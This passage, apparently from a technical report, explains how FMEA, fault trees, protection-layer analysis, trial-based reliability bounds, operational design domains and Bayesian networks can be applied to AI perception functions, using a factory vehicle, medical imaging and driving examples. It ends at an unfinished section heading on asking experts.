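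Schmitt and colleagues also provide a free worksheet with the steps, failures, causes and practices already filled in. Like HAZOP, it uses guide words. For preprocessing, *missing* leads to badly handled missing values, *incorrect* to wrong scaling, and *too little* to inadequate preparation of the features the model learns from. The suggested practices vary in quality. The paper recommends optimising the settings to address an unsuitable choice of algorithm, but this would not make the algorithm suitable. Schmitt gave better advice for the same failure in an online talk two months later, Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), which was to understand the problem, document the data, and compare two or three models under the same conditions.

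The method is most useful for tracing a known weakness to its origin. Krzysztof Pennar, one of the paper's authors, pointed out in the talk that analysts often respond to a perception error by asking for more training data, when the data may be fine and the labels systematically wrong. If labellers at the factory had left out every worker half hidden by a pallet, another 10,000 images labelled under the same instructions would make the error worse.

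The method's premise, in Schmitt's words, is that "if we have a quality process we'll have a quality model". In a car factory, this rests on long experience of how a loose bolt affects a wheel. In machine learning, the link between process quality and model quality is much less certain. A manufacturer can check 1,000 labels, find 20 wrong and record an error rate of 2%, which is the kind of measurement that Khlaaf finds missing. But if the 20 errors are scattered at random, they may not harm the model, and if they all concern crouching people, the model may learn to ignore anyone who crouches. Process FMEA therefore replaces an unknown failure rate with a measurable defect rate whose effect on the model is unknown.

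The speakers at the Torc event said that the method would not find every unknown hazard and does not replace a hazard and risk analysis of the whole system. The severity scores have to come from a system-level FMEA, because nobody can judge how serious a wrong label is without knowing what the vehicle does with the result. Asked how rigorous the mitigations must be, one speaker said that the worksheet would not determine this. He suggested starting from a limit on the system's failure rate and working out how many of, say, 1,000 images have to be correct. He said the numbers were made up, and he did not explain how to do this difficult conversion.

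The first paper presented a concept without a worked application. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) reports on the method's use for autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots, and adds two stages. In "Step Zero", the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system before anyone requests data. A new step 5 covers how to build the "ground truth" (the right answers that the model learns from) or, for a model that learns by trial and error, the reward signal. The original eleven steps had no separate step for labelling, although the speakers repeatedly mentioned labelling errors in their answers. The 2026 paper also introduces new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection, because teams had found the traditional ones ambiguous when applying them to model development.

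### Listing the ways an AI output can fail

Looking at the development process doesn't tell a team what the vehicle might do wrong on the factory floor. For this, Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems*, return to the 2019 car industry handbook. It lists seven ways in which any function can fail, and they add an eighth, *early*. The list concerns what a function delivers and not how it works inside, so a team can use it on a brake, a program or an AI model. The examples here are for the factory vehicle:

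| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| No function | The detector gives no output |
| Partial function | It labels a person as a pallet |
| Degraded function | Its distance estimates get worse over several months |
| Intermittent function | It detects a worker in one image, loses them in the next and finds them again |
| Unintended function | It reports a person where there is nobody |
| Exceeding function | It overestimates the distance to a person |
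| Delayed function | It reports a person after the vehicle should have braked |
| Early function | It reports the end of a slow zone before the vehicle gets there |

Campean and colleagues noticed that the categories depend on the kind of output. A distance is continuous, so it can be too large or drift gradually. They argue that a label such as "person" cannot exceed its target or degrade gradually, because it is a category. They class a wrong label as partial function.

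They tried the list on a cruise control system that reads speed limit signs. Its AI module outputs the limit and the distance to the sign, and has to finish before the next image arrives. The two outputs can fail separately, since the system may read a sign correctly but misjudge its distance. Drivers of real cars with this feature complain that it brakes hard after reading too low a limit and speeds after missing a sign. The list classes both reading a 30 as a 60 and reading a 60 as a 30 as partial function, though the two errors endanger people in different ways, so the team would have to separate them itself.

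An FMEA team can start from the list without any failure rates, but it needs a specification, because engineers judge each failure in the same unit as the function. "Overestimates the distance" becomes a usable row once someone has decided whether an error of 20 centimetres is acceptable. Campean and colleagues also want the specification to grade delays in advance, so that the team does not judge lateness by its consequences, which belong in another column.

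### An unreliable model with a doctor behind it

Mercolli and colleagues, who work in nuclear medicine at Bern University Hospital, deal with the unknown failure rate by assuming that the model is unreliable and asking what the rest of the process can do about it. They had reason to be pessimistic. They trained a model on CT scans from 131 patients to outline the liver, and its outlines overlapped well with the correct ones in test images, with a score of 0.857 out of 1. They then changed one of the test images very slightly:

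altered image = original image + ε × sign(gradient of the model's error with respect to the image)

This moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount ε, whichever increases the error. The altered scan looked almost the same to a person, but the model's outline was clearly worse. Such an attack on a hospital's scans is unlikely, but the test shows that a good average score does not guarantee stable results.

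Mercolli and colleagues apply FMEA to a generic process in which a model marks possible tumours on a scan and physicians then decide on the treatment. They score each failure mode by multiplying its ratings for occurrence, severity and detection, in that order. A hardware failure scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5 because it is rare and obvious. An unsuitable input scores 2 × 5 × 3 = 30. A model that is not robust scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, with the worst possible detection rating because nothing shows that a tumour has been missed. They warn that these values are illustrative and that such scores are subjective and can vary widely.

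The exact occurrence score matters less here than it did for the factory vehicle. The next highest RPN in the analysis is 120, so the unreliable model ranks first at any occurrence score of 2 or more. A team that cannot measure a frequency can at least use this kind of check to see whether its priorities depend on it.

The detection score of 10 applies to the model on its own. In the full process, a patient receives the wrong prescription only if the model errs and the physicians miss the error. Mercolli and colleagues would therefore lower the detection score in a second round of the analysis. They give no new figure, but a 4, for example, would reduce the RPN from 240 to 96. The lower RPN would reflect a safer process around an equally unreliable model.

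How much safety the physicians' review adds depends on how independently they judge. The same analysis also lists a faulty output from the model as a cause of physicians misreading the scan, with an RPN of 6 × 10 × 2 = 120. A physician who studies the scan before seeing the model's marks is a better check than one who starts from the marks. Mercolli and colleagues are uneasy about relying on a single barrier, and recommend that hospitals regularly test the model themselves with a set of normal, corrupted and deliberately difficult images.

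For the factory vehicle, Chambers also lists human monitoring among the current controls for misinterpretation. A physician can take several minutes over a scan, but a vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second covers three metres in two seconds. In that time, the person monitoring it would have to notice that it had failed to detect someone and stop it.

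## Fault trees and protection layers: combining causes that may not be independent

An FMEA worksheet covers one failure per row, but many accidents need several failures at once. If the factory vehicle's camera misses a person, the vehicle may still stop because another sensor detects them. Analysts use fault tree analysis (FTA) to work out which combinations of failures are enough to cause an accident, and how likely those combinations are. FTA began at Bell Laboratories in 1962, in a study of the Minuteman missile's launch controls. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) warns that a team cannot make a fault tree by joining the rows of an FMEA, because the rows don't show how the causes are related.

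### Gates, cut sets and probabilities

The team starts from one unwanted event, the top event, and asks what could directly cause it. It then asks the same about each cause until it reaches basic events, which it does not break down further. Events are connected to their causes by OR gates, where any one cause is enough, or AND gates, where all of them must occur.

Suppose the top event is that the factory vehicle hits a person standing in its path. The vehicle has two detectors, and either one can make it brake. A small tree might have three basic events, with made-up probabilities for each time someone is in the way:

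| Basic event | Probability |
|---|---|
| C: the camera system misses the person | 0.01 |
| L: the LiDAR system misses the person | 0.01 |
| B: the brakes fail | 0.00001 |

The vehicle hits the person if C and L both occur, or if B occurs. A cut set is any combination of basic events that causes the top event, and it is minimal if removing any one event would stop it from causing the top event. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {C, L} and {B}. The second has only one member, so the team can identify the brakes as a single point of failure before it has any numbers.

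NASA gives these formulas for the two gates:

P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X and Y)

P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X)

Both are true of any two events. If X and Y are independent, meaning that one doesn't affect the probability of the other, then P(Y given X) equals P(Y), and the analyst can multiply the two probabilities. For the vehicle, this gives a double-miss probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Including the brakes raises the total to about 0.00011, or one collision in 9,000 encounters.

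But a person half hidden by a pallet is hard for both sensors to detect. If the LiDAR system misses half the people the camera system misses, the probability of a double miss is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and the vehicle hits someone about once in 200 encounters. That is 46 times as often as if the misses were independent. Testing each detector separately would not reveal the difference, because each still misses one person in 100.

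Dependence between failures matters much less under an OR gate than under an AND gate. Adding the probabilities under an OR gate can only make the result too high, which errs on the safe side. Under an AND gate, multiplying the separate probabilities makes the result too low whenever the failures tend to occur together. Backup systems add AND gates to the tree, so this error affects the parts meant to make the vehicle safe.

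### The same cause in two places

Chambers drew a fault tree for a collision between the factory vehicle and a person or object. It includes failures of obstacle detection, path planning and the control system. The basic events, numbered 1 to 11, include concept drift, algorithmic blind spots and an inability to reconcile conflicting objectives. Event 2, "insufficient or biased training data", appears in more than one branch.

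Using the same number both times is good practice. NASA does this for a human error that can disable several components, so that the calculation treats it as one event. What the repetition means for safety depends on the gate that joins the branches. Suppose that poor training data (T) can make both obstacle detection and path planning fail. Detection can also fail because of glare (G), and planning because of a programming defect (D). If either failure is enough for a collision, the tree simplifies to:

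(T or G) or (T or D) = T or G or D

Here the only danger is that a careless analyst counts T twice. If a collision requires both failures, the result is:

(T or G) and (T or D) = T or (G and D)

T is now a single point of failure, even though the AND gate in the drawing seems to require two failures. For example, if the recordings used to train both functions contained no crouching workers, the detector might miss one and the planner might treat the space as free.

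To find such a shared cause, a team has to break the detector's failure into its causes. NASA advises developing a tree far enough to reveal dependencies, but only as far as the available data support. These two aims conflict for an AI function. A team can estimate from test images how often the camera system misses a person, but if the tree stops there, it doesn't show what the camera system has in common with the planner. Extending the tree to "insufficient training data" shows the connection, but nobody can assign a probability to that cause.

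Insufficient training data is also not really an event, because the gaps in the data are constant and only the presence of a crouching worker varies. The INHIBIT gate in fault trees suits this case, since it lets a cause have its effect only if a stated condition holds. NASA's example is a rubber seal that fails only below a critical temperature. A team could treat the gap in the training data as the cause and the crouching worker as the condition. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) stays at the higher level and includes a malfunction of the trained sign detector as one basic event in its tree for an emergency braking system. The paper defines this event as insufficient performance and lists random hardware failures separately.

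### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

A fault tree can only include the shared causes that somebody thought of. Engineers therefore often add an allowance for the rest under the heading of common-cause failure. NASA's examples include a design flaw in several identical parts, valves installed backwards, and vibration or moisture that affects everything nearby.

The usual allowance is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also disables its backups. If each of n components fails with probability p, then:

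P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

In a NASA example, three components each fail once in 1,000 times. If they are independent, all three fail together once in a billion times. If only 1% of failures have a common cause, all three fail together once in 100,000 times, which is 10,000 times as often. Adding a fourth component would barely reduce that rate, because the probability of a common-cause failure does not depend on the number of components.

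In lecture slides on dependent failures, Zio (2025) gives a more extreme example. Fifteen components operate in parallel, each with a failure probability of 0.2. If they failed independently, the probability of all fifteen failing would be below one in ten billion. But they share a power supply that fails with a probability of one in 100,000. NASA calls results of one in a billion or lower "fictitious" because the team has generally overlooked a more likely cause.

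For conventional equipment, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 derives β from a checklist about design, installation and operation. A checklist that asks whether cables run along separate routes is little help with two neural networks that learned from the same pictures. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how often two networks make mistakes on the same images. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and calculated the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide. If both networks have the same error rate p, the chance that both are wrong is:

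P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

For small p this is close to p² + ρp, so ρ plays much the same role as β. ρ was 0.71 when the two networks learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from separate ones. Changing the network's architecture or its starting values had almost no effect on ρ.

The networks trained on separate images differed more from each other, but they were also slightly less accurate, at 89.7% instead of 91.2%. Putting these averages into the formula shows that both networks would be wrong on about 6.5% of the letters in either case, so separate training data did not make the pair any safer. Independent networks with the same accuracy would both be wrong on only about 1%.

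The researchers also sorted the letters into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were. In the most uncertain group, the correlation was between 0.25 and 0.45. In the least uncertain group it was 1.0, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other was wrong too. If the factory vehicle's two detectors behaved like this, their agreement that a path is clear would be weaker evidence than if their errors were independent.

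These were toy networks, and Gottschalk and colleagues say that the results do not carry over directly to sensors as different as a camera and a LiDAR. They also imitated different sensors by showing the networks three-dimensional digits from different directions. The correlation between the networks' errors fell further, but the errors were still far from independent.

A manufacturer could measure ρ for its own detectors, but showing that it is low enough takes a lot of data. If each detector misses one person in 1,000 and the target is one double miss in a million, ρ can be no more than about 0.001. Demonstrating this would take roughly 3 to 14 million test cases by the paper's formula, depending on the confidence required. Testing the complete system directly would take about as many.

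### Hard scenes make separate detectors fail together

Errors can be correlated even if two detectors have nothing in common except the world they observe. Suppose that one scene in ten is difficult, and that each detector misses 10% of people in difficult scenes and 0.1% in easy ones. Each then misses about 1.1% of people overall, and multiplying the two rates gives one double miss per 8,400 people. But even if the errors are independent within each kind of scene, both detectors miss the same 1% of people in difficult scenes, which alone amounts to one double miss per 1,000 people across all scenes.

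A team that knows which conditions are difficult can calculate the tree separately for different conditions, such as dark corners and well-lit aisles. Otherwise, it can use a statistical model that lets the error rate vary between situations. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated driving, describes a beta-binomial model of this kind for redundant sensors, alongside the ordinary binomial model, which treats their errors as independent. It also says that developers must analyse how independent the sensors are, or model the dependence, before relying on separate test targets for each sensor.

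Deliberate attacks create another kind of dependence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone sending phishing messages learns from the first 100 failures before making attempt 101. Similarly, someone trying to make the factory vehicle crash would look for an input that fools both detectors, so multiplying the detectors' ordinary error rates would be a poor way to estimate the attacker's chance of success.

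### HSE's protection layers

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a shorter calculation for a single route to an accident. The team estimates how often an initiating event occurs and multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failing when needed. In effect, LOPA puts all the safeguards under one AND gate.

In one of Chambers's two scenarios, drift in the AI function causes a navigation error that would lead to a collision about once in ten years. Four safeguards could prevent it:

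| Safeguard | Probability of failure | Chambers's note on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector puts the vehicle into a safe state | 0.1 | May fail together with the main AI if both learned from similar data |
| Operator overrides the vehicle remotely | 0.1 | Depends on the operator's fatigue and reaction time |
| Redundant LiDAR-based system avoids the collision | 0.01 | Different sensor and algorithm reduce shared failures |
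| Operator presses a hard-wired stop button | 0.1 | Independent of the AI software |

The expected frequency of a collision is therefore:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 a year

This is one collision in a million years, against a target of no more than one in 100,000 years. The multiplication treats every safeguard as independent. The notes raise doubts about some of the safeguards, but Chambers does not adjust his figures for these doubts. He concludes that teams cannot assume independence, because AI failures can spread across software boundaries.

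The effect is easy to calculate. In the table below, only the first result comes from Chambers's worksheet. The others change his assumptions and leave his numbers as they are:

| Assumption | Collisions a year | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| All safeguards are independent | 0.000001 | 10 times lower |
| The anomaly detector always fails when the main AI does | 0.00001 | Equal |
| Whenever the remote override fails, so does the stop button | 0.00001 | Equal |
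| The anomaly detector and the LiDAR-based system both fail when the main AI does | 0.001 | 100 times higher |
| All of these dependencies exist | 0.01 | 1,000 times higher |

The stop button is independent of the AI software, as the worksheet states, but not of the remote override, because both need a person to notice the danger and act in time. If one operator is responsible for both and is looking at another screen, both will fail. A worker near the vehicle with their own stop button would be a more independent safeguard.

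The kind of drift determines whether the anomaly detector fails together with the main AI. The detector should flag a floor darkened by oil, because the images look unusual. But after the factory repaints its lanes, the images still look normal, so the main AI could steer into a new walkway without the detector flagging anything.

Safeguards rarely fail together every time, so the true figure probably lies between these extremes. If the two operator safeguards are independent, the result is 0.001 × a × l, where a and l are the probabilities that the anomaly detector and the LiDAR-based system fail once drift has misled the main AI. The scenario meets its target only if a × l is at most 0.01. So if the anomaly detector misses half of these errors, the LiDAR-based system can miss at most one in 50. A manufacturer could roughly estimate both probabilities by repainting a test area and recording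 what each system does.

Chambers's other scenario, in which a person unexpectedly enters the vehicle's path, relies less on AI. Its safeguards include an anomaly detector and the LiDAR-based system, but also conventional safety laser scanners, with a failure probability of 0.01, and fences, with a failure probability of 0.1. The calculated frequency is one collision in ten million years, against a target of one in a million. If both AI safeguards failed whenever the main AI did, this would rise to one in 10,000 years. That is also 100 times the target frequency, but the scanners and fences would still prevent 999 out of 1,000 collisions.

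### When an output is only slightly wrong

Each event in a fault tree either occurs or doesn't. NASA notes that partial failures, such as a valve that opens partway, are hard to model because they can occur to so many different degrees. Many AI errors are also partial, and several small ones can add up.

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 1.5 metres per second and plans to stop 50 centimetres from a person. It overestimates the distance by 20 centimetres and reacts 0.2 seconds late, which adds another 30 centimetres. Dust on the floor adds 10 centimetres to the braking distance. The vehicle travels 60 centimetres too far and hits the person. If the team had counted only distance errors above 25 centimetres, delays above 0.25 seconds and increases in braking distance above 15 centimetres as failures, none of the basic events in its fault tree would have occurred.

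The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had detected her but did not classify her consistently. According to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), the radar registered a vehicle 5.6 seconds before the impact. The LiDAR system then switched between "vehicle" and "other", and later between "bicycle" and "unknown". Because the label kept changing, the car never determined where she was heading. A fault tree with the basic event "pedestrian not detected" would have missed this route to a collision.

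Overconfidence is even harder to represent as an event, because it is a property of many outputs taken together. A well-calibrated detector will still sometimes report with a score of 0.9 that a path is empty when someone is standing in it.

The usual solution is to set a threshold above which an error counts as a failure. In *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), a system has a fault when it does not meet a defined property, and it may continue to work in a degraded form while its error stays within a limit. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) likewise conservatively treats a perception error as a failure once it is large enough. A threshold works well for a single output, but when errors add up, the team has to set the limits together. In the stopping example, limits of 15 centimetres for distance, 0.1 seconds for delay and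 15 centimetres for braking would allow a total error of 45 centimetres, which fits within the 50 available. The drawback is that many harmless errors now count as failures. For an unstable label, the team could add an event such as "no consistent track for half a second".

Another answer is to give events more than two states. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of a car with two sensors. One sensor misses a normal-sized object 3% of the time if the object is largely hidden from view, 1.5% if it is partly hidden and 0.5% if it is not hidden. A two-state event would have to count "partly hidden" as either hidden or visible, and either choice would give the wrong rate. The example also includes dense traffic, which hides objects from this sensor and makes the other one less reliable. A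 standard fault tree would treat traffic and hidden objects as independent, so Gansch and colleagues replace the tree with a Bayesian network, a diagram that can represent such links.

### Different sensors and simple safeguards

Designers have to change the vehicle to make the safeguards more independent, because better calculations do not affect independence. They can use different kinds of sensors, as Chambers does, or add a safeguard that contains no AI.

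Bloomfield and Rushby accept that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than single ones, but say that nobody has a feasible way to prove that the components fail independently. Some situations are hard to interpret with any sensor. They therefore regard diversity as good for modest confidence and seek the strongest protection by other means.

Their model is a nuclear power station, which usually has three levels of control. An operating system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes if conditions approach the edge of the safe range, and a shutdown system stops the plant if they go beyond it. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strict safety target. The limitation system makes expensive emergency shutdowns rare, and it can do this without proof that it is independent.

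On the factory vehicle, a second AI detector could serve as the limitation system, slowing the vehicle early when the two detectors' outputs differ. The shutdown system could be a conventional safety laser scanner that cuts power to the motor whenever anything is too close. The scanner would not need to distinguish people from pallets, so gaps in the training data could not affect it.

Bloomfield and Rushby see a serious drawback in using such simple guards for self-driving cars. The guards may brake too late, too often or too abruptly, and emergency braking does not prevent every kind of accident. In a factory, a slow vehicle can usually stop without endangering anyone behind it. But if the scanner stops it for every pallet, production will suffer, and managers may be tempted to shrink the protected zone until the vehicle no longer has enough room to brake. The scanner can also miss obstacles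 outside its beam. If the beam is at ankle height, it will detect a worker's legs but not a load that sticks out from a shelf above.

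## Estimating how often an AI output is wrong, and in what conditions

Fault trees and protection-layer calculations require a failure probability for the AI function. The figures used so far for the factory vehicle are assumptions, which a manufacturer can replace with estimates from tests. But a miss rate measured on a well-lit floor is weak evidence about the vehicle's miss rate in glare, so the team also has to find out how often each condition occurs.

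### Trials without a failure

Suppose the vehicle meets n people in a series of trials and detects all of them. Its true miss rate p may still be above zero. If it is, the probability of n detections in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 detections in a row, the team can state with 95% confidence that the vehicle misses at most one person in 100. If the true miss rate were higher, 300 detections in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. A bound of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 detections in a row. If the vehicle misses one person, the bound after n trials is about 4.7/n, so the team needs roughly 47,000 trials to reach one in 10,000.

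The formula is valid only if the trials are independent and represent the conditions of use. Camera images are often not independent. A camera that takes ten images a second records 30,000 images in 50 minutes. If they show only 100 encounters with people, most of the images are near copies of each other, and the team has closer to 100 trials, with a bound of about 3%. The team can avoid most of this problem by counting each encounter as one trial, but if the vehicle meets 200 people a day, 30,000 encounters take 150 days.

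Unrepresentative trials can be more misleading. Suppose that low sun causes glare on the polished floor in 2% of encounters, and that the vehicle then misses one person in 100. In all other conditions it misses one in 100,000. Its overall miss rate is about 2.1 in 10,000, roughly twice the limit of one in 10,000. If the team runs all 30,000 trials on the night shift, when there is no sun glare, it has a 74% chance of seeing no misses and concluding that the vehicle meets the limit. If 2% of the trials included glare, the chance of seeing no misses would be only 0.2%.

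A retrained model is a new model, so its count of successful trials starts again at zero. Retraining may leave most of the behaviour unchanged, but the team would need separate evidence for that. The team also cannot correct a miss by adding the image to the training data and rerunning the same trials, because a second run without misses would mainly show that the model had learned those trials.

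### Weighting each condition by its share of use

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, the paper with the underwater vehicle, deals with varying conditions explicitly. It divides the possible inputs into cells, estimates how often inputs from each cell occur in use, and estimates the failure rate within each cell. The overall failure rate is then a weighted sum:

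overall failure rate = sum over all cells of (share of use × failure rate in the cell)

With glare as one cell and everything else as another, the factory vehicle's miss rate is:

0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00021

If glare becomes more common, perhaps because the factory removes some blinds, its share might rise to 10%:

0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00101

The miss rate is now almost five times as high, although nobody has changed the model. The team can also use the sum to decide what to improve. At a 2% share, halving the miss rate in glare would lower the total from 0.00021 to 0.00011, while halving it everywhere else would barely change the total.

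Testing the cells separately lets the team recalculate the total miss rate when the share of glare changes, without repeating the trials, but it does not reduce the number of trials. To keep the total below 0.0001, the team could allow each cell to contribute half. The miss rate in glare could then be at most 0.0025, which takes 1,200 trials without a miss to show. The other cell, which covers all other conditions, needs about 59,000.

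The paper's own cells are much smaller than "glare". Each is a tiny region of similar inputs that should all have the same right answer. This relies on the observation that, in image collections, pictures of different kinds of things always differ by at least some minimum amount, so one label should be right for everything in a cell smaller than that minimum. The researchers estimate each cell's share of use by smoothing over a collected data set, then feed the model random inputs from the cell and count the wrong answers.

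In a toy example, the inputs were points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The weighted estimate of the failure rate was 0.0049, compared with 0.0030 if every cell had counted equally. The weighted estimate was higher because the model's errors were concentrated near the border between the two classes, where points were most common. However, the model's error rate on ordinary test data was 0.018, almost four times the weighted estimate.

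Part of that gap may come from cells that contain no labelled data. The method assigns each of these cells the label that the model predicts most often for random points in it. If the model is consistently wrong in a cell, the method counts its wrong answers as correct. The paper acknowledges that this is a strong assumption and suggests paying people to label more data. The upper confidence bound in the example, 0.004899, also looks too low. With the variance listed in the paper, the paper's formula gives about 0.0088. It gives the published bound only if the listed variance is actually a standard deviation.

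Each colour image from the underwater vehicle consists of 196,608 numbers, which makes far too many cells to go through. The researchers therefore trained a network to compress each image to eight numbers, estimated the shares of use in this compressed form, and tested a random sample of cells. They tested the underwater vehicle only in simulation, but they also tried the method on a real wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. Training the robot's model to resist small changes to its input lowered its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. The researchers warn that such a large loss can make a model less reliable overall, even if it has become more robust.

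The method needs data that represent actual use, but developers often collect balanced data, with as many examples of rare objects as of common ones. It also treats the estimates for different cells as independent, which the paper calls hard to justify in practice. A few broad cells are more practical for a factory, because a light sensor can measure how often glare occurs. But a broad cell hides differences within it. For example, the miss rate in glare is an average over standing and crouching workers, so it will rise if a new task makes more of them crouch.

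### Writing down the conditions

A weighted sum needs a list of conditions, and the operational design domain (ODD) is a natural place to start. For vehicles, an ODD usually covers scenery such as roads, environmental conditions such as weather, and moving objects. Khlaaf proposes an ODD for AI systems in general, with five categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Application domain | Manufacturing, health, finance |
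| Users and other people involved | End users, data labellers, people the data describe |
| Vector, or where in the system a hazard arises | Sensors, training data, source code |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, race |
| Assets | Data, computing equipment, staff |

The assessor fills in every category for each hazard and looks for hazards that arise from combinations. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin cancer classifier is trained on too few images of darker skin and is more likely to miss cancers in patients with such skin. For the factory vehicle, combining "training data" with "disability" might lead the team to ask whether the labelled images include anyone in a wheelchair. A list of lighting conditions and floor types would not prompt that question. But Khlaaf's categories don't include lighting or floors, so the team would have to add them, for example from the automated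 driving taxonomy she builds on.

Khlaaf considers these boundaries essential for general-purpose models, which have too many possible uses to assess together. She would require a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and compares this to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general. The categories help a team find hazards but do not show how often those hazards occur.

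Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024), in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*, try to go from the ODD to a quantity of risk. They compare the ODD with the target domain, which is the set of real conditions in the place where the system will work. They also consider behaviour competencies, meaning the things the system can do, such as changing lanes. At deployment, the remaining risk is the sum of two terms:

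ODD term = target domain − ODD

behaviour term = target domain / intersection of target domain and behaviour competencies

Suppose the factory's target domain consists of dry floor, floor in glare and wet floor, and the ODD includes only dry floor. The first term is then the set {floor in glare, wet floor}. This is a useful list of what the design does not cover, but it isn't a probability and can't be added to a ratio. Counting its members would give 2 whether the floor was wet every day or once a year. In the second term, if the vehicle has every behaviour it needs, the intersection is the whole target domain and the ratio is 1, so the formula would give even a perfect system some remaining risk.

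The first formula becomes usable once the team weights each condition by exposure, as in the cell model. The figures here are invented:

| Condition outside the ODD | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Contribution to the overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor in glare | 2% | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Wet floor | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.00005 |

The vehicle is five times as likely to miss someone on a wet floor as in glare, but glare contributes four times as much to the total misses. To estimate risk, the team would also have to account for how often a miss leads to an injury and how severe the injury would be. Excluding glare from the ODD lowers the total only if the vehicle stays out of glare in operation.

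Stettinger and colleagues describe two ways to set the ODD's boundary. A team can include only conditions it has tested, or it can group the cases where the system fails and exclude them with a safety margin. For the factory vehicle, the second approach might mean finding the brightness at which detection begins to fail and setting the limit well below it. Either boundary can be too cautious or too ambitious. If the remaining risk later exceeds the acceptable level, they recommend restricting where the system operates or what it does, and bringing it to a safe stop if too little overlap remains.

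### Estimates while the vehicle is running

To stay within its ODD, the vehicle has to detect when conditions fall outside it. Stettinger and colleagues describe scope compliance, or whether a model is being used within the scope of its training and test data, as a significant source of uncertainty in AI outputs. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, developed the uncertainty wrapper partly to address this source. The wrapper is a layer of software around an existing model that attaches an estimate of the chance of error to each output, and developers can add it without looking inside the model or retraining it.

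A wrapper accounts for three sources of error: the model's mistakes in good conditions, poor input quality, and use outside the intended scope. To build one, the team collects labelled test cases with measurements of conditions such as brightness or dirt on the lens. A decision tree sorts the cases into groups with different error rates, and the team calculates an upper bound on each group's error rate. While the vehicle is running, the wrapper finds the current situation's group and looks up its bound. A separate check estimates whether the situation is within scope.

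Suppose a team tests 30,000 independent encounters in normal light and 300 in strong glare, with no misses in either group. The 3/n formula gives bounds on the miss rate of 0.0001 and 0.01. The vehicle could then drive at 1.5 metres per second in normal light and slow to 0.5 in glare. The model's confidence score might not trigger this slowdown, because it can be just as high for a washed-out image as for a clear one. The glare bound is higher only because there are fewer test cases, but slowing down is appropriate until the team has collected more.

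The estimate is still an average over a group. If the decision tree splits only by brightness, a crouching worker in normal light gets the same low estimate as a standing one, even if the detector nearly always misses crouching workers. The team cannot add "crouching" as a measurement, because the vehicle would have to detect the worker before it could tell whether the worker was crouching. Wrappers therefore work best for conditions that another sensor can measure. The team also needs to re-estimate the bounds after drift.

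### Bayesian networks and intervals

When several conditions affect one another, a flat list of cells becomes hard to manage. The Bayesian networks that Gansch and colleagues use in place of fault trees can represent such links. Each node is an event or state, an arrow from one node to another means that the first influences the second, and each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of the states that influence it. The smallest useful network for the factory vehicle has two nodes, with an arrow from "glare" to "missed person":

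| Quantity | Probability |
|---|---|
| Glare | 0.02 |
| Missed person, given glare | 0.01 |
| Missed person, given no glare | 0.00001 |

Calculating forwards gives the same total as the two cells did, about 0.00021. But the network also works backwards. If the vehicle has missed someone and nothing else is known, the probability that there was glare is:

P(glare given miss) = (0.02 × 0.01) / 0.00021 ≈ 0.95

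An investigator should therefore check for glare first. If the light sensor's log rules it out, the cause must be one of the much rarer misses in normal conditions. The team could extend the network with nodes for the season and the state of the blinds, which both affect glare. But the probability tables grow quickly. If ten yes-or-no conditions directly influence one node, that node needs 1,024 probabilities, and most factories would have data for only a few.

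The network's result is only as accurate as the figures in its tables, so a team that is unsure of them can enter intervals instead. Suppose the team knows only that glare occurs in 2% to 10% of encounters and that the vehicle misses between 0.5% and 2% of people in glare. The overall miss rate is then between 0.00011 and 0.0020. If the limit is 0.001, the team cannot tell whether the vehicle meets it. If data from a light sensor narrow the share of encounters with glare to between 2% and 3%, the upper end falls to 0.0006, and the team can conclude, without more detection trials, that the vehicle meets the limit. The sensor would have to run through the winter, when the sun is low.

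An interval doesn't indicate which of its values are more likely, so many analysts use probability distributions instead. They run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain quantity and recalculates the result. They can then state, for example, that "there is a 90% chance that the miss rate is below 0.001". Such a statement depends on the shape of the distributions, and a team that has only a lowest and a highest value has no evidence for that shape.

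### Asking experts

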